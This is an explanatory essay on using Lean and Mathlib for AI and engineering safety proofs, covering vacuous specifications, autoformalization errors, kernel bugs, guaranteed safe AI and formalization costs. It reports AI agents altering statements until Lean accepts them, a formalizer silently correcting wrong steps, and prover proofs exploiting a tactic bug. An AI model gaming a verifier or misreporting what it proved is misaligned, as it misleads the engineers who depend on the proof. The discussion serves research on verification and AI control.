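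Testing is a poor substitute for proof. Fountoulakis and colleagues examined the top five entries in a 2026 competition for fast programs that factor matrices on graphics cards. Some competitors used AI coding agents to write their entries. All five entries had passed every test in the competition, and the winner was 107 times as fast as the standard routine. On 1,050 further cases from the competition's test generator, the winner failed 155, the other four each failed at least 3, and the standard routine failed none.

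The same group is building a Lean library of numerical analysis called VSCL, with AI agents writing the statements and proofs. In November it had 1.7 million lines and included material from all 28 chapters of Nicholas Higham's *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms*, a standard reference on rounding errors. To test the library, the group had an AI agent prove 60 results from research papers, both with and without it. With the library, the agent took less than half as long on average when the library contained at least one substantial result that the proof could use, and about 3% longer when it contained none.

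VSCL's error bounds assume the standard model, without overflow or underflow. FloatLib and Tunnell's library have theorems about when actual formats satisfy that model, but connecting VSCL's bounds to actual arithmetic is still future work. Until then, an engineer can prove in Lean that an algorithm is accurate under the standard model, and separately that a single addition on the chip obeys that model, but has to connect the two proofs without library support.

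## Whether a formal statement says what its author means

After an engineer has made all these connections and Lean has accepted a theorem about the car, someone still has to check that the theorem means what the engineer thinks it means. Some of Mathlib's definitions give surprising results.

### Default values

A Lean function must return a value, so Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0, as well as derivatives that don't exist and integrals that aren't finite. Subtraction of natural numbers also stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0.

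These values save mathematicians a lot of work. The *Differential Calculus* chapter of the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* explains that without them, users would have to prove that a function is differentiable every time they mentioned its derivative. Many formulas also become true without conditions. On Lean Zulip in 2023, Kevin Buzzard gave the standard example, (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which holds even when c is 0 because both sides are then 0. Sébastien Gouëzel's example was the change of variables formula for integrals, which users can apply without checking that the integral exists, because if it doesn't, both sides are again 0.

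The default values don't lead to contradictions. A rule that fails for them, such as (a/b)·b = a, needs an extra hypothesis, here that b isn't 0. One alternative is to add "undefined" as a third truth value. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, rejects this because mathematicians would have to give up classical logic.

In a specification, though, nobody may notice that a default value has made a claim true:

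| Expression | Mathlib's value | What an engineer could prove |
|---|---|---|
| v²/(2b) when b = 0 | 0 | A car without brakes has a stopping distance of 0 meters |
| v′ when a car hits a wall and v jumps from 20 to 0 | 0 | The car never slows down by more than 5 meters per second squared |
| m − x in whole meters, when the car is past the obstacle | 0 | The distance left before the obstacle is never negative |

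The car's processor would compute a different stopping distance, because dividing a positive floating-point number by 0 gives infinity. Wayne warns in *divide by zero* that a good convention for a theorem prover isn't necessarily a good one for a programming language. For the crash, the engineer can avoid the problem by using Mathlib's HasDerivAt, which states that the derivative exists and has a given value.

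### Infinite harm with an expected value of 0

The integral is probably the most dangerous case, because it is how Mathlib expresses expected values. Suppose that a system causes harm of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and, in general, 2ⁿ with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The expected harm is

2·(1/2) + 4·(1/4) + 8·(1/8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Mathlib defines the ordinary integral of a function as 0 unless the function is integrable, meaning that it is measurable and its absolute value has a finite integral. The expected harm in Lean is therefore 0, and an engineer can prove that it is at most 0.01. The proof is short. It shows that the harm isn't integrable, cites Mathlib's theorem that the integral is then 0, and finishes with 0 ≤ 0.01.

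Suppose that an emergency stop limits the harm to 1,024. The first ten terms of the sum still add up to 10. The remaining cases have a total probability of 1/1,024 and a harm of 1,024, so they add 1. The expected harm is 11, in Lean as well as on paper. Someone who compared the two systems by their ordinary integrals would choose the one without the emergency stop.

Models of accidents often use distributions with no upper limit on harm, even though a real accident cannot harm more people than exist. Dividing one noisy measurement by another can also produce a distribution with no finite mean, as can happen when a car's time to impact is calculated by dividing distance by speed.

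There are two simple repairs:

```
-- provable, although the true value is infinite
∫ ω, harm ω ∂μ ≤ 0.01

-- repair 1: require integrability
Integrable harm μ ∧ ∫ ω, harm ω ∂μ ≤ 0.01

-- repair 2: use the integral that can be infinite
∫⁻ ω, ENNReal.ofReal (harm ω) ∂μ ≤ ENNReal.ofReal 0.01
```

Both repaired statements are false for the system without the emergency stop, so nobody can prove them. The second repair uses a different integral, written ∫⁻, whose values range from 0 to infinity. This repair also needs a separate proof that the harm is measurable, because the integral can be too small for a non-measurable function. The engineer also has to avoid converting the result to a real number. The Lean community's *Integration and Measure Theory* explains that Mathlib's conversion function sends infinity to 0, which would bring the original problem back.

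Mathlib's theorems offer some protection. The theorem about multiplying an expected value by a constant has no conditions, but the one about adding two expected values requires both functions to be integrable. Without that requirement it would be false. If X is the harm above, Mathlib gives both X and 1 − X an expected value of 0, but they add up to 1, whose expected value is 1. An engineer who used the 0 in a longer calculation would therefore probably get stuck, but one who stopped at "expected harm is at most 0.01" would not.

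### Empty assumptions, missing conditions and changed definitions

Even when default values aren't involved, a formal statement can be wrong because nothing satisfies its assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI systems. An early version of one problem was about the smallest period of a sequence, so it assumed that no smaller number was a period. The smaller numbers included 0, and every sequence repeats after zero steps. Nothing could satisfy the assumption, so any conclusion followed from it. Similarly, a safety claim about every run of a hybrid program is true if the program has no runs.

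A missing condition can make a theorem false, or much easier to prove than its author intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a well-known database. The Lean version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until the AI system Aristotle found a trivial proof.

A missing condition and a default value can together make a formal statement false. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to translate into Lean the claim that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent left out the claim's assumption that every matrix in the set has an inverse. Mathlib gives a matrix without an inverse the default inverse 0, so the set that contains only the zero matrix meets all the conditions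 in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity matrix.

A statement can also use the wrong definition. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 translated into Lean a theorem that counts the commutative groups with n elements. The Lean version compared the groups using Lean's built-in multiplication instead of each group's own, so they all counted as the same group and the total was always 1, even though there are two such groups with 4 elements.

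The mistakes that make a statement false do the least harm, because the proof fails and the engineer has to find out why. If a statement is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

### How often AI systems get a statement wrong

Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks and had eight AI systems translate them into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well-formed and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10.

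The best system was an agent based on GPT-5.2 that could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 198 of its translations, and the judges accepted 131 of those. Human reviewers then checked the other 67, and a majority of the reviewers found 54 wrong. At least 27% of the translations Lean accepted therefore didn't mean what they should. For Kimina-Autoformalizer, a specialized model from 2025, the figure was more than half.

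Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce more well-formed statements, but the judges rejected a larger share of them. Without any tools, it produced 54 well-formed statements, of which the judges rejected 9. With error messages alone, it produced 203, of which they rejected 76. The agent would change a statement until Lean accepted it, and some of the changes altered its meaning. The judges accepted 83% of the statements that took the agent one or two steps, but only 12% of those that took 19 or more.

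Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Lean accepted at least 94% of the translations that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote without tools. Two AI reviewers found one wrong translation by GPT-6 Astra and three by Opus 5.5, or 0.5% and 1.4% of their well-formed statements. These figures are minimums, because the reviewers checked only translations that GPT-5.2 had already rejected, and Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers. The textbooks are also online, so the models may have seen them in training. The improvement is probably real, but a safety specification is likely to be harder to translate than a textbook theorem because it may need definitions that nobody has written.

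AI systems also have trouble faithfully translating statements that are wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that formalizes students' proofs step by step. Experts judged its translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. One of the main causes was that Lean rejected a student's mistaken statement and the system quietly corrected it. If an engineer's specification contained a mistake, a system like this might prove a corrected version and leave the engineer believing the original was right.

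### Ways to catch a wrong statement

One defense is to prove statements that should hold if the definition is right. For expected harm, an engineer might check that a constant harm of 1 has an expected value of 1. Mathlib's ordinary integral passes this test. A better test is that more harm never lowers the expected value, and the emergency stop example fails it. It also helps to prove that at least one system satisfies the assumptions, and that a system known to be dangerous, such as a car without brakes, violates the specification.

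Some of these tests can run automatically. Isabelle has long had tools that search for counterexamples, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote similar checkers for Lean. In FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 problems, these checkers found 141 defects that Lean could confirm, 55 of them by a counterexample. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses a different test for problems that have a single answer. If Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 12 and another that it is 15, the statement must be wrong. The test flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had translated. Across all the systems tested, it flagged 225 statements, including 17 that two AI judges had both rated faithful. The judges reversed all 17 ratings when they were told that Lean had accepted two answers.

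Tests find only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, so people still need to read the statements. Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, in their work on elliptic equations, print each Lean statement next to the ordinary mathematics it is meant to express. They count a result as established only if Lean has checked the proof and a person has compared the two statements. The comparison is needed because Lean can accept a statement that doesn't say what was meant, as it did when they made an early mistake with the constant C.

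Human readers, however, also disagree with each other and miss errors. Three reviewers gave the false statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of reviewers agreed only about 70% to 75% of the time on the translations that the judges had rejected. They also missed some errors that Lean could confirm, such as a dropped condition that a ≤ b.

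AI reviewers are now about as good as people at this task, at least for textbook mathematics. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 examine each rejected translation with access to Lean, and then had GPT-6.1 Sol check each verdict. This review found 47 of the 57 errors that a majority of the human reviewers had found. GPT-5.2, an older model, was much less precise. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues had it look for specific kinds of error, it found 91% of them, but about three quarters of its warnings were false alarms. False alarms are acceptable for a safety proof, because the specification may be only a few pages long.

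An engineer can also have two people or AI systems formalize the specification separately, and then try to prove in Lean that the versions are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations, and a program proved 113 equivalent but couldn't settle the rest. A proof of equivalence rules out a mistake that appears in only one version, but not a misunderstanding that both authors share. Shared misunderstandings are a particular concern when both authors are AI systems, because different models tend to make similar mistakes.

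### Kernel bugs and independent checkers

Independent checkers can't detect a wrong statement, but they protect against bugs in the kernel. After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to make Lean accept a false theorem. Lean's developers fixed them in August. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.33.1 (2026), one of the bugs didn't affect the independent checker nanoda, which also rejected both false proofs that exploited another. But it accepted the false proof that exploited the third. This record somewhat supports running several checkers, despite Paulson's doubts about their value.

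According to Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026), all three bugs required deliberately constructed input, so an engineer is very unlikely to trigger one by accident. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted is more likely to exploit such a bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three of the proofs published for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug in one of Lean's tactics. The proofs looked successful, although the kernel had never checked them in the normal way.

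For a safety proof, a wrong statement is still a much greater risk than a kernel bug. Even the best models get some textbook statements wrong, while people found the kernel bugs of 2026 by looking for them. Running a few extra checkers takes little work, so an engineer should do it whenever an AI system has written the proof, and spend most of the remaining effort on the statement.

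## Whether these libraries can support safety proofs about world models

Even a theorem that means exactly what its author intended is about a car in a mathematical model, not a real car. Guaranteed safe AI makes that model an explicit part of the proof so that people can examine it.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define the approach by three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, such as a proof or an upper bound on the chance of failure. Each component can be weak or strong:

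| Component | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator<br>3: models of cause and chance that experts have fully checked<br>4: models proved to follow from the laws of physics | 5: none needed, because the claim holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets<br>3: hand-written, for limited properties<br>6: hand-written, for comprehensive properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
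| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 2: standardized tests<br>6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever<br>9: a proved bound on the chance of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The car's world model would be at level 3, since experts can check its few equations but nobody has derived them from physics. The specification would also be at level 3, and the verifier would be at level 9. Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee.

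Testing alone takes a long time to reach the same confidence. To be 95% sure that a car hits the obstacle in at most one approach in 100,000, an engineer would need about 300,000 test approaches without a collision, all under the conditions in which people will use the car.

In the formal definition, the world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions for what happens next. A single distribution is enough for noise with known probabilities, but a set is needed for Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. For example, an engineer may know that a sensor's typical error is between 5 and 10 centimeters, but not how likely each value in that range is. The guarantee then has to hold for every distribution in the set.

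Lean can express this without much new theory, because a theorem can begin "for every Markov kernel in this set". If the distribution may change from step to step, the theorem has to cover every allowed sequence of kernels. Mathlib's Ionescu-Tulcea theorem already allows a different kernel at each step.

### Machines that demand a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes using proofs to control what powerful AI systems can do. An AI system would write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification. Chips, drones and DNA synthesizers would check the proof and would not operate without one. People would not have to trust the AI system, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. One checker for the Metamath system has only 300 lines of Python.

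"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that AI can be controlled only if it is built to provably meet safety requirements. The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a theory can be proved from that theory. The paper concludes that if a computer's safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it.

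If a computer with finitely many states is safe, then in principle this can be proved by checking every state. But the proof could be far too long to write down, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that the system is unsafe. A proof also rules out only the attacks that the model includes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

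Tegmark and Omohundro's list of open problems includes proofs of probability bounds for programs that involve chance, and a formal account of the approximations physicists use. Both are also gaps in today's libraries.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest effort of this kind is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple started it, and Nora Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that AI systems could run things like energy networks under mathematical guarantees.

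ARIA has since changed that plan, cancelling an £18 million project to develop specialized AI and moving the money to tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it also dropped a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems. Instead, it is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA attributes the changes to general AI systems improving faster than it had expected. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, still lists car controllers and medical devices as possible later applications.

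The thesis proposes a common mathematical language for world models, based on category theory, which studies how processes fit together. Connecting two processes gives another process, as composing two Markov kernels gives another kernel. The language should cover continuous and discrete motion, neural networks, and both kinds of uncertainty. Its state spaces need only be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover them. The car's distances and speeds qualify because closed discs of radius 1, 2, 3 and so on cover the plane.

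Little of this seems to rest on Mathlib so far. The thesis cites proof assistants as a tradition to build on, but doesn't name Lean or Mathlib. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects, including one on supermartingale certificates. Together, these projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the new languages. Some of the teams may well use Lean, but someone still has to turn a written definition into code before anyone can prove a theorem with it.

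### The car's claim in full

For the car that brakes for an obstacle, the claim is

P(x(t) ≥ m for some t from 0 to T) ≤ ε,

where x is the car's position and m the obstacle's. Let T be 10 seconds and ε be 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. The world model might say:

- The car starts at least 60 meters from the obstacle, at no more than 20 meters per second.
- Every 0.05 seconds, a sensor measures the remaining distance. The chance that its error exceeds c meters is at most 2e^(−50c²), which holds for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters. The car knows its speed v exactly.
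- If the processor asks for a braking rate of at least 5 meters per second squared, the car slows by at least that much. It never speeds up.

The proof can treat the probability of large errors separately from the car's motion. The probability that a given reading's error exceeds 0.6 meters is at most 2e⁻¹⁸. There are 200 readings in 10 seconds, so the probability that at least one error exceeds 0.6 meters is at most 200 · 2e⁻¹⁸, or about 6.1·10⁻⁶, even if the errors are not independent. The rest of the proof shows that if all the errors are at most 0.6 meters, the car never reaches the obstacle.

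For that, the network has to ask for a braking rate of at least 5.01 whenever the reading is at most

v²/10 + v/20 + 1.6.

At a speed v of 20 meters per second, the distance v²/10 + v/20 + 1.6 is 42.6 meters. The first term is the braking distance, the second is how far the car can travel before the next reading, and the 1.6 meters cover the sensor error plus a margin of one meter. If the processor's rounding changes the network's output by at most 0.01, the car decelerates by at least 5 meters per second squared.

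Suppose that at some reading the remaining distance is at least v²/10 + 1. If the network brakes, this bound holds until the next reading, by the braking argument for hybrid systems. If the network doesn't brake, the reading was above the limit, so the car has room to continue for 0.05 seconds. By induction, the car always stays at least a meter from the obstacle.

The table grades each lemma on the four-step scale as of December 2026. Grade 1 means the mathematics can be stated, 2 means a separate project has proved the main theorems, 3 means those theorems are in a shared library, and 4 means they come with automation and computation.

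| Lemma | In Lean | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 sensor errors are at most 0.6 meters, except with probability 6.1·10⁻⁶ | 3 | |
| The equation of motion has exactly one solution between readings | 3 | 4 in Isabelle |
| The distance stays at least v²/10 + 1 through every round of reading and braking | 2 | 4 in KeYmaera X |
| The network asks for at least 5.01 whenever it should | 2 | 2 in Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra |
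| Rounding changes the network's output by at most 0.01 | 2 | 4 in Rocq |
| The chip carries out the program in the proof | An assumption | Partly proved for C code in Rocq |

Proving the network lemma takes an extra step, because verifiers usually bound a network's output over boxes and the limit on the reading is a curve. The engineer can divide the speeds into 40 strips, each half a meter per second wide, and use the highest limit in each. The network then has to brake up to 2 meters earlier than necessary.

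An engineer could probably prove this claim in Lean today, largely because the world model is simple. If gusts of wind push the car at every instant, the distance argument no longer works between readings, and the proof may need a continuous-time supermartingale, for which the Lean theory is still incomplete.

The engineer could avoid that theory by assuming that no gust reduces the braking rate by more than 0.5. The original proof then works with a rate of 4.5 and a longer braking distance. This needs much less mathematics, but the car has to brake early on calm days too.

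### Lemmas that don't join

An engineer could prove each lemma in the system with the best tools for it and then combine the results. This is easiest for the sensor lemma, whose result is a single number. The engineer could copy 6.1·10⁻⁶ into another system as an assumption, but that system would not check the proof behind it.

The network lemma is about a function with perhaps thousands of weights. If a network verifier, Rocq and Lean each load the weights from a file, someone has to show that all three build the same function. Vehicle, a language by Daggitt and colleagues, solves part of this problem, but Lean isn't among the four proof assistants they used it with.

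The rounding lemma is about both real numbers and floating-point numbers, and Rocq and Lean each have their own definitions of both. In February, DSLean's translations from Rocq covered only exact arithmetic. Even within Lean, TorchLean, FloatLib and Lean's own Float would have to round 32-bit numbers the same way.

To prove the distance lemma, the engineer could use KeYmaera X's logic inside Lean through dLean, but would still have to show that a run of the encoded program is the same as a path x(t) in the probability claim.

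For this car, the simplest solution is probably to prove everything in Lean, even where another system has better tools.

### One general library or several specialized ones

The car's proof uses integrals, derivatives and probability in a single statement, which is the main argument for a general library. The sensor lemma uses Mathlib's theorem that the probability of a union is at most the sum of the probabilities, which was not developed specifically for cars.

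Generality also helps when the model changes, for example from a car to a drone, because Mathlib's theorem on differential equations covers both.

AI tools provide another argument for building on Mathlib rather than a new specialized language. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critical essay by Andrew Dickson, Omohundro pointed out that many AI provers train on Mathlib. He reported that several experts expected such systems to reach the level of a human PhD by 2026, and the systems have since gone well past that level. A new language would start with no such training data, though this probably matters less as AI systems get better at learning unfamiliar languages.

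The argument for specialized tools is that engineers don't describe machines the way mathematicians do. Someone who knows cars can check KeYmaera X's short formula for the braking loop. Describing the same loop in Mathlib would require extra definitions, each of which could contain a mistake.

Ammann sees a problem with choosing any single specialized language, because real systems mix several kinds of model. She also thinks today's proof tools are too tailored to human users. Her programme's goal is to store models and proofs as structured data instead of text files, so that many AI agents can work on and check them in parallel.

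These aims are compatible if specialized languages are defined in terms of a general library. dLean already works this way. ARIA's common language could too, since category theory is one of Mathlib's stronger subjects. If ARIA builds a separate system instead, its users will have to redo or import the probability theory and analysis that Mathlib already has.

### No theorem shows that the model is right

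The most serious objection would remain even with better libraries. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can prove the symbols match the world.

His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions. The proofs didn't cover the other 80%, which includes broken hardware and the landing itself.

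He also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, since it could have a faulty transistor or a hidden back door. Ammann's thesis lists the same problem among the programme's open questions.

Dickson is right about what a theorem can show, and supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly don't dispute it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. A test driver who reports a million safe miles assumes that future roads will resemble past ones, but may not say so in the report. ARIA likewise asks, in its current funding call, for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

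A conditional proof is still useful because engineers can see from its assumptions what to test. For the car, they can measure the sensor's errors and the braking rate on many roads, which is easier than testing every combination of speed, distance and noise.

The model can also include a bound on its own error. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most δ at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe for n steps in the model, the real system is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and the car's 200 steps, the chance of a failure due to model error is up to about 2·10⁻⁴, which is 20 times the ε in the theorem. To benefit from the proof, the engineer needs a much smaller δ, and the evidence for it has to come from measurement.

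Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a whole set of possible human behaviors, because nobody can predict accurately what people will do. For example, a car that takes 4 seconds to stop needs about 8 extra meters if a pedestrian might walk towards it at up to 2 meters per second. Calculating this distance doesn't require a model of the pedestrian's psychology. But a car that allowed for every person on the sidewalk to step out at any moment could hardly move through a city.

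Another reply is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. A monitor compares what happens with what the model allows, and a backup controller takes over if the two don't match. The backup is necessary because switching off a moving car's controller isn't safe.

Monitoring can, however, detect a problem too late. Suppose ice reduces the braking rate from 5 to 3 meters per second squared. The car starts braking about 42.6 meters from the obstacle, and only then can a monitor measure that the braking is too weak. From 20 meters per second, the car now needs 67 meters to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12 meters per second, whatever the backup does with the brakes. The monitor would have to detect the ice beforehand, for instance from the temperature, and that requires another model.

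Engineers already accept this kind of uncertainty when they rely on structural calculations even though real steel has flaws. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with a modern rate below 0.4% per decade, and they credit better theory for the improvement. Better materials and inspections surely helped too. Dickson uses the same comparison to argue that structural calculations give estimates, not guarantees. The car's theorem gives a guarantee about the model and, combined with measurements, an estimate of how the car will behave on the road.

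### Harm, biology and open-ended behavior

The replies work best where engineers agree on the equations and can measure the quantities in them, as they can for cars, aircraft and electronics. A formal model can match software even more closely, because a program is already a formal object. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified components resisted sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter that carries people.

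An engineer can specify that a DNA synthesizer must not produce any sequence on a given list, but specifying that it must not produce anything harmful is far harder. Dickson notes that a leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that the biology required is wildly beyond the state of the art. One commenter on Dickson's essay objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made, because their examples include synthesizers that can't make "certain pathogens". The objection is fair for this example, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that would limit a sequence's risk of harmful use in general.

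Omohundro replies that physicists already know the laws behind everyday life. Another commenter answers that knowing the laws isn't enough, because scientists need experiments to work out even the ways water freezes under pressure. A level 4 world model therefore seems realistic for a simple device but not for a patient.

The terms in claims about people are hard to define formally. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome has a value between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default value for what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one.

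Lean could express this definition easily, but the result depends on the alternatives and values the engineer chooses. Suppose that a car brakes hard and bruises a passenger, an outcome with value 0.9, and that the default value is 1. If the only alternative in the model is a crash, with value 0.1, the braking caused no harm. If the model also includes braking earlier, with value 1, the braking caused harm. But even then, if the default is set to 0.8, it caused no harm. Mathlib can't supply the right alternatives or values, and people may not agree on them.

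Specifying open-ended AI behavior combines these difficulties. A commenter on Dickson's essay asks how anyone would specify that a program never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. The specification would have to describe every system the program might affect. A measurable proxy for harm may also stop tracking harm once a capable AI system optimizes for the proxy.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental. Part of the argument is that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone doesn't rule out useful proofs, since verifying neural networks is also NP-complete and engineers do it for small ones. The definitions missing from these libraries are a harder problem, because more computing power doesn't supply them.

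An engineer can still prove narrower claims about a system whose behavior is open-ended, such as that an agent can send data only through a particular channel. This claim involves only programs and messages, which a proof assistant can define. Proving it could show that the agent stays in its container, but not that the messages it sends through the channel are harmless.

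## How much work the missing mathematics would take

Although no library can supply an agreed definition of harm, textbooks already explain the missing parts of stochastic calculus, control theory and partial differential equations in detail, so it is possible to estimate how much work formalizing them would take.

The usual way to estimate the work is to multiply the pages of source text by the lines of formal code per page and the effort per line. Reviewing the code, merging it into a shared library and maintaining it add to the total. A related measure is the de Bruijn factor, which Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) defines as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the human one. If a printed page has about 40 lines, 400 lines of code per page is a factor of 10. The factor depends heavily on the subject. A commenter on the post reports factors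 of around 1,000 for three AI-assisted Isabelle projects on Turing machines, because the bookkeeping is laborious.

### From a week per page to $200 per page

In 2005, Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalizing a page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person about one 40-hour week. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook applies their figure to OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. If a page of research takes 20 times as long as a textbook page, a person would need 132,800 hours to formalize the paper, compared with the 17 hours GPT-6 Astra took.

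That comparison exaggerates the saving because it compares hours of labor with hours of elapsed time. A commenter on Cook's post puts the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, without giving a source, and equates this to about 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. If that is right, AI reduced the cost by a factor of about 13, not 8,000.

Better cost figures come from *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), an experiment at Meta in which AI agents formalized a 500-page graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics. Some agents wrote definitions and statements, others proved them, and reviewer agents checked the mathematics and the code before anything entered the shared version. In a week, the agents formalized all 340 of the book's main definitions and results, including the proofs, in 130,000 lines of code. The team estimates that this cost $100,000,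 or $200 a page and 77 cents a line. About half of the text the agents read was wasted because of technical problems, so the team expects that the same models could do the job for a third to a tenth of the price.

Other projects in 2026 were much larger. Rammal and colleagues built AutoformBot, a system that organizes thousands of agents, and applied it to 26 textbooks and sets of lecture notes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof that dozens of agents wrote with occasional instructions from one researcher. The company Axiom Math worked on two of the longest texts in mathematics. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) is about the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, and *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* is about an open reference work on algebraic geometry.

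In the table, a dash means that the announcement gives no figure. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models read and write.

| Project | Text the agents followed | Lines of Lean | Time | People and computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues: combinatorics | A 500-page textbook with complete proofs | 130,000 | 1 week | About 30,000 agents, $100,000 |
| Rammal and colleagues: AutoformBot | 26 textbooks and sets of notes, about 4,100 pages | 484,000 | About 1 week per book | At most a few messages a day from people, 183 billion tokens |
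| Anthropic: Fermat's Last Theorem | A survey by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor | 13 million | 11 days | Dozens of agents, 6 billion output tokens |
| OpenAI: Navier–Stokes | A proof that OpenAI's agents had just found | — | 17 hours | GPT-6 Astra |
| Axiom: finite simple groups | About 15,000 pages in over 500 articles | 43.1 million | 24 days | Dozens of agents, 31 named contributors |
| Axiom: Stacks Project | A 7,500-page reference work | 16 million | — | — |

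The agents always had a detailed proof or textbook to follow, which people had written for every project except OpenAI's. Textbooks also exist for the fields that safety proofs need, so these cases are a fair guide to how much work formalizing those fields would take.

A text doesn't remove all the difficulty, however. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they gave the agents an initial plan, found a problem in a published argument and had to prove the result another way. Wiles's paper on Fermat's Last Theorem has 129 pages, so 13 million lines is about 100,000 per page. Much of that code must be theory that the paper only cites. A textbook explains more of its own background, so lines per page is a more useful measure for textbooks than for research papers.

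### An estimate for the missing fields

One standard textbook per field gives a rough idea of how much is missing. The page counts are approximate.

| Field | Textbook | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic calculus | Karatzas and Shreve, *Brownian Motion and Stochastic Calculus* | 470 |
| Markov chains with infinitely many states | Meyn and Tweedie, *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability* | 600 |
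| Ordinary differential equations | Teschl, *Ordinary Differential Equations and Dynamical Systems* | 350 |
| Numerical methods for them | Hairer, Nørsett and Wanner, *Solving Ordinary Differential Equations I* | 530 |
| Partial differential equations | Evans, *Partial Differential Equations* | 750 |
| Control | Khalil, *Nonlinear Systems* | 750 |
| Hybrid systems | Platzer, *Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* | 640 |
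| Optimization | Boyd and Vandenberghe, *Convex Optimization* | 700 |
| Learning theory | Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, *Understanding Machine Learning* | 400 |

The books total about 5,200 pages. Lean's libraries already contain parts of them, so 5,000 is a reasonable round number. Rounding error isn't on the list because the numerical analysis library VSCL already includes material from Higham's textbook on the subject.

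The size of the resulting code depends on which project the engineer takes as a guide:

| Lines per page | Source of the figure | Total for 5,000 pages | Size relative to Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | AutoformBot, notes on probability | 250,000 | 0.1 |
| 150 | AutoformBot, notes on partial differential equations | 750,000 | 0.3 |
| 260 | Combinatorics textbook | 1.3 million | 0.5 |
| 400 | Near AutoformBot's maximum, for algebraic geometry | 2 million | 0.8 |
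| 2,100 | Stacks Project | 10.5 million | 4 |
| 2,900 | Finite simple groups | 14.5 million | 6 |

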